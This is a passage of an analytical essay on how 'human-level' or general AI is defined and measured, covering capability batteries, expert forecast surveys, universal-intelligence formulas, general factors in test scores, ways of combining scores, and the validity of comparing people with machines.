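
The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but the newer model did not improve in every area. Twelve of the points came from visual and auditory processing and from the parts of working memory that involve images or more than one sense, because GPT-4, as tested, could neither see nor hear. Another 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve. For retrieval, both models scored four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

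GPT-4 was the most powerful model available when the Future of Life Institute wrote that contemporary systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Its score of 27 per cent does not refute that sentence, because "becoming" implies no minimum level of ability and the institute didn't have these ten abilities in mind. The score does suggest that the institute was optimistic when it claimed in its FAQ that such systems were already human-competitive at "a very wide variety of tasks", at least if that variety is meant to extend beyond text.

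The "well-educated adult" is also an idealised person. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent means mastering everything in the battery, not just matching someone with a college degree. Their sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from university calculus. Few graduates could answer all three. A deaf graduate would lose most or all points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. So a system could score below 100 per cent and still be as generally intelligent as many people whom everyone calls intelligent.

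The researchers admit several other limits. The examples are specific to English and to one culture, the knowledge questions are only a selection, and the battery leaves out physical skills. Equal weights are one choice among many, and adding up the scores makes sense only if intelligence is one quantity. The researchers warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness. A system with full marks for everything else and none for long-term memory storage would score 90 per cent but have a kind of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores, and they say the total does not predict how much work employers will automate.

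Hendrycks and colleagues base the total score on descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect people to grade the systems by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train their models on the questions, but two graders could give the same system different scores. It also leaves nobody responsible for updating the scores. On 19 August 2026, their web page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The figure of 57 per cent therefore describes a system from 2025, and it would be a mistake to use it to measure the distance that remains today.

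### Forecasts for near-synonyms

The AI Impacts survey is the best-known evidence that forecast dates differ between definitions of human-level AI, which suggests that the differences between the definitions are not small. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked 1,714 of them about high-level machine intelligence and 774 about full automation of labour. Each respondent matched three dates with three probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

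The averaged forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and the same chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

This gap of 69 years is very hard to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task that makes up any job, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Earlier surveys also found a large gap. In 2022 the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers expected full automation much later than high-level machine intelligence, with even odds after 122 years.

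Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed, but they offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one before the question about occupations, and thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

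Each of these explanations implies that respondents did not apply the definitions as written. Their forecasts also varied with the format of the question, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, and the other half estimated years for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group put the 50 per cent point 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole 69-year gap to the definitions. The survey does show that a date for "human-level AI" means little without the exact question respondents were asked.

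The name of a milestone doesn't show exactly what a survey asked. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) uses "high-level machine intelligence" to mean a computer that can carry out most human professions, which is much easier than carrying out every task. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median estimate of even odds for high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The later estimate of 2047 falls inside that range, although it is for the harder milestone. This overlap doesn't show that the two surveys agree, because they asked different questions of different groups. The largest group among Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents was 72 people at a conference on AGI, and only 29 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

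An exact definition would not make forecasters agree either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which in 2025 forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, and there is little room for argument about what would count as a solution. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent and another quarter put it at 30 per cent. They understood the question in the same way but had very different expectations of the technology.

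### One system under five definitions

An existing system can also count as AGI under one definition but not another. Aguilera Briones uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition he considers, the claim holds only for those that count performance at tasks. It fails for the *Levels of AGI* grid, for the ten abilities and for Chollet's measure of learning, and economic definitions can't settle it without data on how much labour the systems have replaced. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise. But he argues convincingly that the claim uses the demanding phrase "well-educated adult" while replacing "all" with "many". Similar disputes followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's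 president suggested that people might later call this model the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

A harder case would be a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at any computer-based task that takes up to a week, but forgets everything it learned at the end of each week. It could draft a contract, reconcile accounts and fix software, but it could not build up knowledge of a client from one week to the next.

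OpenAI's Charter doesn't make clear whether the system would count as AGI. The system may qualify if screen work makes up more than half of economically valuable work, which is more likely if work is measured by wages than by hours. The result also depends on the period of comparison, which the Charter doesn't specify. The system outperforms an employee in any single week, but over two years the employee learns which suppliers are dishonest and which colleagues need reminders, and may well overtake it. It is also unclear whether a system is "highly autonomous" if someone has to brief it again every week.

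The system performs at the Expert level on the grid of Morris and colleagues because it reaches the 90th percentile. It is less clear whether it counts as narrow or general. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, but they don't specify how long the learning has to last or whether any task is compulsory. If learning that lasts a working week is enough, the system is an "Expert AGI", one level above what most people have meant by AGI. If it isn't, the system is classed as narrow, along with spelling checkers, which is odd for a system that can do a week of almost anybody's office work. The critics are right here that the grid needs more than two degrees of generality.

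This system does not qualify as high-level machine intelligence, which requires it to do "every task", because it can't rewire a house. It would fail even if "every task" covered only mental work, because some mental tasks, such as supervising a doctoral student, take months and build on earlier work. The system also falls short of full automation of labour, because surgeons and truck drivers don't work on a screen. It might still automate some whole occupations, if their work can be divided into pieces that each take a week or less and don't depend on earlier ones.

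The system also falls short of AGI under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. If it keeps nothing from one session to the next, it gets no points for long-term memory storage and can't score more than 90 per cent. If it remembers until Friday, it might earn a few of those points, but would still score below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count it as memory if the system wrote notes during the week and read them on Monday. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one, such as rereading a huge amount of text because it cannot retain any. They argue that these workarounds become inefficient and break down when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. This may be right about the systems of 2025. But people also use diaries and filing cabinets at work, and employers accept this, so anyone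 who compares the system with an office worker has to decide beforehand whether both may use their notes.

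## Whether intelligence is one quantity

Height is a single quantity, so any two people are either equally tall or one is taller. Fitness involves several abilities. A marathon runner can outrun a weightlifter but lift less, and nobody can say which of them is fitter without deciding how much each ability counts. "Human-level intelligence" is a definite point only if all the abilities involved fit on one scale, as the phrase suggests. A system that outperforms most professionals for a week and then forgets everything it learned is more like the weightlifter, better than people at some things and worse at others. Theorists have tried to define a single scale for intelligence mathematically, and psychologists have looked for one in test scores.

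### A formula that leaves people out

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any agent, without using humans as the standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they review psychologists' definitions and find three common features: an individual deals with surroundings it does not fully know, has some goal, and succeeds by learning and adapting. They then express each feature mathematically.

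An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, somebody repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or problem can be described this way.

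The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
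- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

An agent scores higher on this formula if it does well in a wider range of environments. Legg and Hutter point out that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Deep Blue would therefore do well in very few of the environments in the sum.

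The environments must be weighted somehow, because infinitely many of them cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though a five-term formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

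*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The objection is a good one because simplicity, which may be a sensible guide when guessing, here also determines which successes count. Noughts and crosses has a very short program, but a hospital ward would need an enormously long one, so an agent's success on the ward would add practically nothing to its score. People could learn little from such a scale about effects on society.

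Nobody can calculate the score exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, so a computer can get ever closer to the true value but may never reach it.

### The choice of reference computer

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A task that takes one short command on one machine may take pages of instructions on another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to specify a reference machine before K has a definite value.

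The choice of reference machine is harmless for many purposes. A translator from one machine's language to another's has a fixed length, so switching machines changes K by no more than a constant. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that switching machines can greatly change intelligence scores. Any behaviour that a program can produce, even doing nothing, scores as close as one likes to the maximum on some reference machine. AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, scores close to the minimum on others. Hutter himself invented AIXI and helped to invent the measure.

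One of their constructions shows how this happens. It uses an environment in which the agent's first action fixes its reward for ever, at 1 for one choice and 0 for the other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Every agent that happens to make the rewarded choice scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however good they are at anything else.

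That machine is absurd, but an ordinary disagreement about weights can also change the ranking. Suppose there are two environments. System A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, and system B has 0.5 and 0.7.

| Weights of the two environments | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

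A is ahead if the first environment has more than five ninths of the weight, and B is ahead if it has less. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore put A ahead, and under Legg and Hutter's formula they mean that the program for the first environment is two bits shorter than the program for the second. On a machine where the two programs are equally long, the weights are equal and B is ahead, so a two-bit change in relative program length reverses the order without any change to either system.

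Leike and Hutter call their rigged machines unnatural and want to find a natural one. They report that Markus Müller tried to do this in 2010 by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that the problem has no solution when posed that way. One could also require a machine with short translations to and from some ordinary computer, but the result would then depend on which computer one chose.

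The weights would not matter if one system did at least as well as the other in every environment. A third system that scored 0.95 and 0.75 would beat both A and B whatever the weights. But Leike and Hutter also prove that this never happens across all computable environments, because for every agent, some environment rewards exactly its choices and punishes all others. To say that one system is better than another without choosing weights, one first has to choose which environments to leave out.

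### Learning quickly instead of performing well

An agent can do well on Legg and Hutter's measure by memory alone. Leike and Hutter note that a program could store what AIXI would do for a large number of steps and look up the answers. Many people would say such a program was not intelligent at all. Chollet's definition explains why, because it defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and this program only looks up stored answers.

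In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. This efficiency takes into account what was built into the system (its priors), how much practice or data it has had (its experience) and how different the new tasks are from the ones it practised (the generalization difficulty).

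Suppose two students pass a Portuguese exam with the same mark, one after 100 hours of study and the other after 600. They have equal skill, but the first seems to be the better learner. If she grew up speaking Spanish, the comparison is much less clear, which is why Chollet adjusts for priors. A language model that gets the same mark after training on more text than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes also has the skill, but its mark shows little about its intelligence in Chollet's sense.

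*Universal Intelligence* raises a similar question, whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult makes fewer mistakes. Legg and Hutter reply that the answer depends on how much time one allows for learning. They argue that solving a hard problem immediately mostly takes experience, and that anyone who tries every possible answer will eventually solve it, so intelligence lies in adapting quickly.

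*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, praises Chollet's definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficient learning. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test intelligence in his sense, and meant them to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. Aguilera Briones warns that a high score may show an aptitude for that class of puzzle and not intelligence in general. Chollet also holds that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence, starting from similar built-in knowledge. His definition therefore relies on a human standard, and researchers still have to choose the range of tasks, just as they had to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

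A system's learning speed matters to claims about risk in much the same way as its inner workings do. It helps predict what the system will do in situations nobody has tested, but a slow learner can do just as much damage once it has the skill.

### The argument that people are not general either

Some researchers object to "human-level" by arguing that even if there were a scale of generality, people would not be near the top of it.

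Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that "human-level intelligence" does not specify a reference group, which can be fixed by choosing one. His second objection, that human competence depends on the task, is harder to answer. People evolved and grew up with a narrow range of tasks, and they fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines. Majumdar builds a formal theory on this point, in which a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, the frequency of each task, a scoring method, and a limit on time and computing.

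Majumdar proves that generality is relative by considering one task a system does well and one it does badly. The system is general if the first is the only task that counts, and fails to be general if the second is. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that all lists of tasks are equally good, since nobody would propose a list of one task. Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a general system stop being general. His proof supports a weaker claim, because it covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail at 5 per cent of tasks, for example, the proof requires changing more than 5 per cent of the mix.

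Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues make the same case with examples in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but ordinary computers play far better, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Bats find their way by echo, which people cannot do well. People find walking easy and chess hard because their ancestors needed to walk. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

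Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected in 2025 that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of all three. They are right that an ability "in principle" is of little use here, because a home computer from 1985 could also compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

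A better reply, which Goldfeder and colleagues attribute to Hendrycks and colleagues and to Morris and colleagues, is that human breadth is the only example of general intelligence anyone has. A standard can be useful even if it is arbitrary. The length of a metre is arbitrary, but builders can make walls that meet because they all use it. Similarly, "as broad as a well-educated adult" can describe a definite range of abilities even if that range is a tiny part of what is possible.

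The range of human abilities is also a reasonable standard for a claim about society, because people built their institutions around the tasks that people can do. A machine that could do all of those tasks would affect nearly every institution, unlike one that could only navigate by echo. The range works less well as a safety limit, because a system could do great harm through an ability that people lack, such as attending to a million computers at once.

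### The general factor in people

The worked example assumed that systems A and B were each good where the other was bad. If abilities usually rise and fall together, the choice of weights matters much less, and one number may describe a system almost as well as ten. Test scores can show whether abilities do vary together in this way.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at fitting shapes together. He proposed that this is due to one underlying quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence. Psychologists now estimate g with factor analysis or similar methods, which find the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people.

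The more of the variation in scores this total captures, the better one number can stand in for the separate scores. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, the best single total captures 46 per cent of the variation, compared with 10 per cent if the tests had nothing in common.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for people at 40 to 60 per cent. He also summarises the evidence that g is more than an accident of particular tests. When psychologists independently assemble different sets of tests, the general factors they find correlate above 0.95, and g helps predict school results, job performance and health.

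The existence of such a factor does not show what causes it. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small mental processes, and that two tests correlate because they share some of them. According to a more recent theory, abilities support one another as a child develops. On both of the later accounts, g resembles a share index, which summarises share prices but does not move them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes the statistical factor, which is well established, from the idea of a single capacity in the head, which is still disputed.

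The statistical factor g leaves around half of the variation in test scores unexplained. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy places g above broad abilities that vary partly independently of it, so someone with average g can be an outstanding musician.

### The general factor in language models

Researchers can apply the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions, as a test. Ilić and Gignac did so with 591 models and twelve benchmarks in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores, more than it usually does in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75 per cent for 156 models and ten benchmarks.

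The evidence varies somewhat. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers found separate factors for language modelling and reasoning, and an average correlation of only 0.56 between benchmark scores. The average in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.73. Still, the correlations are mostly positive and often strong.

Ilić and Gignac mention two things that could make the factor stronger in models than in people. People get tired and lose concentration during long tests, which makes their scores less consistent, and the benchmarks cover a narrower range than a full human intelligence test. The paper that reports the 75 per cent figure also suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, scores on different benchmarks agree partly because the questions are similar.

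The strength of a general factor also depends on which test-takers are compared. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged four to sixteen, because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly disappears among ten-year-olds. Language models differ from one another much as children of different ages do, since later models are usually better at everything. Krakauer found that one factor captured 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77 per cent after he removed the average improvement over time. The shared trend therefore explains some of the general factor in models, but far from all of it. Overlapping training data could explain some of the rest.

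Ilić and Gignac did not call their factor "artificial general intelligence", because they would expect such intelligence to show in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. According to Krakauer, they concluded that the factor looks more like achievement, meaning knowledge the models have acquired, than an ability to handle new problems. This is Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

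Krakauer's most striking claim is that the general factor has weakened. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
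| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks the rise happened because all the laboratories were taking the same approach in 2023, building larger models and using more data. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as some laboratories began to build models that reason at length before answering or that rely on tools.

The last figure is very weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. With four models, a single factor must capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and it will usually capture a good deal more. Krakauer says that his significance test cannot be applied to this period and that a second factor remains unconfirmed. When he pools the models from all periods, one factor still captures more than 90 per cent. The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 per cent, is slightly better evidence because it rests on eight and seven models. Another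 possible cause of the decline is that the benchmarks became too easy. Once most models get nearly everything right, the small remaining differences may be due largely to chance, so they would not correlate across benchmarks.

Krakauer also finds that the scores left after removing the general factor tend to be negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24 across five benchmarks, and he takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the arithmetic alone would produce almost the same result. All five benchmarks count about equally towards the factor, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. If one is positive, the others have to be negative on balance. Under this constraint, random remainders of equal size would correlate at −0.25 on average, so the figure is no evidence of a trade-off.

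### Where people would be on such a scale

A strong general factor justifies some conclusions. If one model beats another on five varied benchmarks, the first will probably also do better on a sixth benchmark of the same kind. It is also reasonable to say that models in general are becoming more capable, as the open letter did with the word "becoming", without discussing each ability separately.

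But the factor does not show where human performance falls. Krakauer converts it into a score that runs from 0 for the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, o1-preview. GPT-4 gets 58 and GPT-4o gets 86. The sample includes no people, so the calculation cannot show whether a graduate would score 40 or 400. Researchers could give people the same benchmarks, but they would then have to ask whether the questions measure the same thing in people and models.

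A general factor also does not show that a system's abilities are complete. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so an ability that every model lacks has no effect on the result. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so adding that test for these two models would not have weakened a general factor. Among cars, engine power, top speed and price go together, so a statistician would easily find a general factor of car quality, but that would not show that a good car can cross a lake. Krakauer makes the same point when he says that general intelligence in the psychologists' sense is about how abilities correlate, not how many there are.

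If models were better than every human at all the tests in a set, but each model was best at a different test, the general factor would be weak. In that case, the weak factor would be no reason to worry less about what the models could do.

### Turning ten scores into one

Anyone who wants a single number therefore has to choose how to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten abilities equally, so GPT-5's total of 57 is the ordinary average of its ten percentage scores. Another common average, the geometric mean, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

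In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the ordinary average is too generous because it can hide a crippling weakness, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. He says that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term storage, and that a machine's weakest component often limits the whole system.

He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. At p = 1 it is the ordinary average, at p = 0 the geometric mean and at p = −1 the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest single score. Rather than pick one value, Fourati takes the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1 and calls this the coherence-based measure. His results, in per cent, are:

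| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence-based measure | 7 | 24 |

(He puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58, although the scores in his appendix work out at 57.)

GPT-5's geometric mean in this table is 16 rather than zero because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks, which he describes as a minimum detectable level of ability. Using a thousandth instead would raise the geometric mean to about 31, and using a hundredth would raise it to about 39. A hundredth would also raise the coherence-based measure from 24 to about 36. No test of long-term memory can distinguish a millionth of full marks from a hundredth, so a third of that 36 depends on a number that nobody could measure.

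The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning, but zero on one of its five parts, adapting to change. When Fourati combines the five parts with geometric means, the 70 becomes 19 or 5, depending on the weights. He concludes that the original scores are inflated. One could equally conclude that the method gives low scores to any ability with many parts, because a zero is more likely when there are more parts.

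The method also penalizes a single gap in a person's abilities much more than the ordinary average does. A deaf graduate who scores zero for hearing and full marks for the other nine abilities has an ordinary average of 90. Her geometric mean is zero, or about 25 if the zero is replaced by one millionth of full marks, as Fourati does.

Fourati offers some outside support for GPT-5's score of 24 per cent, which is closer than 58 per cent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of Chollet's puzzles. Different versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on it in 2025. But percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by coincidence, and harder or easier puzzles would have produced different scores.

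Fourati's underlying point holds despite these objections, because for some purposes a gap is decisive. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30, the ordinary average would rise by only three points, but GPT-5 might become a much more useful colleague. The geometric mean would reflect that improvement better, since it would rise to more than 50. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the ordinary average next to the stricter one.

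For a claim about risk, the right way to combine the scores depends on the harm. Replacing an employee may require every ability on the list, so the lowest scores matter most. Finding a flaw in a power station's software may require only one or two, and a system that can't remember earlier conversations can still do it, so the highest score is the relevant one. Fourati's family of averages approaches the highest score as p grows very large, but Fourati stops at p = 1. GPT-5's highest score was 100, for mathematics and for reading and writing. The same ten results can therefore give 0, 24, 57 or 100, and anyone assessing how dangerous the system is has to specify its use before choosing among them.

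## Whether people and machines can be scored on the same tests

Every way of combining GPT-5's ten scores assumes that each score means the same for a machine as for a person. Suppose a law graduate and a language model both get 80 per cent in a bar exam. Her mark is decent evidence that she could advise a client, because people who can answer the questions usually have related skills that the exam leaves out. The model may have read the answers during training, in which case 80 per cent overstates its legal reasoning. Or it may have been limited to one-word answers, when it would have got 95 per cent by writing out its reasoning. Scores can therefore be a poor guide to how a person's abilities compare with a model's.

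### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows how to conjugate "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists who study infants and animals rely on it.

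Babies, for example, drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that unsupported things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists put on puppet shows for them in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, apparently in surprise, which suggests that they did know. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the physical obstacle revealed an ability in the babies and gave good reason to think that Nim lacked the ability to learn grammar.

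Firestone recommends the same care with machines, using examples from image recognition. One approach is to give the machine a human limitation. Image-recognition programs can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the photograph that are too small for people to see. When researchers added a simulated human retina to several programs, the changes needed to fool them looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the altered picture briefly also took it for a dog.

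Another approach is to test people under the same limitation as a machine. For example, programs confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as objects such as a "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict, though that is a low standard. Researchers can also adapt the task to suit people and machines separately, just as they reward rats with water and students with money.

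Some differences between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. Human limitations could not explain the gap, because people did better, and neither could the answer options, because both had the same two to choose from. Firestone concludes that the difference was probably deep, at least for the networks of that time.

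He asks whether machines process information as people do, which is a question about being human-like rather than human-level. The method also works for testing whether a machine performs at a human level. Before concluding from a low score that a system lacks an ability, researchers can look for an obstacle in the test, remove it and test again.

### Errors in both directions

A test score can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student who knows the material panics. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers studying language models mostly treat high scores with suspicion but take low scores at face value. Anthropomorphism is seeing human qualities in a machine without good evidence. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite fault anthropocentric bias, which is holding machines to human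 standards without justifying the choice.

One form of this bias is overlooking an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In one study, people beat language models at sentences with clauses nested inside one another, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on. A model's score also depends on how much computation it may use. The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out a long chain of reasoning.

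The other form is to dismiss a machine's method because people use a different one. A program with a general procedure for adding would be competent at addition even if no human adds that way, whereas one that only looked up memorised sums would not be.

Defenders of a model might use this argument to excuse every failure. Researchers found that models could match average people at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Others then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell, which looked like evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf sympathize with this reply but accept that people also have to track positions. The excuse is worth something only if somebody tests it by removing the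 counting and checking whether the scores recover. Lampinen's explanation passed a test of this kind.

*Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin, under which a model has a capability if, in suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. "Reliably" excludes a single lucky success, and "not by coincidence" excludes memorised answers. Somebody must still decide which conditions are suitable.

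How much help a model should get in a test depends on the test's purpose. An employer wants to know how a system will perform in the set-up that staff will use. A misuse assessor has to assume that users will look for a better set-up. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack when asked directly but succeeds after seeing three worked examples, an attacker can supply the examples. An unfairly hard test is therefore dangerous in a safety assessment, even though it looks cautious, because it understates what attackers could do with the model.

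### What a question measures

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have high construct validity for people but low construct validity for machines. For example, the old puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river tests planning in a twelve-year-old who has never heard it, but it tests recall in a language model whose training data included the solution many times.

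The technical name for what is missing here is measurement invariance. A question is invariant between two groups if test-takers of equal ability have an equal chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

A hypothetical example shows what happens when this fails. Suppose that half of all children can plan ahead, and that these children solve the puzzle 90 per cent of the time while the others solve it 20 per cent of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability that a particular child can plan from 50 to 82 per cent. A model that has memorised the solution gives it 95 per cent of the time whether or not it can plan, so the same correct answer is not evidence that the model can plan. If the probability that it can was 50 per cent before the test, it is still 50 per cent afterwards.

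An examiner can check for memorisation by writing a new puzzle with the same structure. If people do equally well on both versions and the model does much worse on the new one, the original did not measure the same thing in people and the model. But a new version can also add an obstacle that affects only the model, as with the shuffled alphabet.

Tests can also have low validity for reasons other than memorisation. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a program that detected skin cancer in photographs partly by relying on rulers, which were less common in pictures of harmless growths. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AIME, an American mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

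Bean and colleagues examined how carefully researchers check such things. They started from 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search, a language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these, 78 per cent defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

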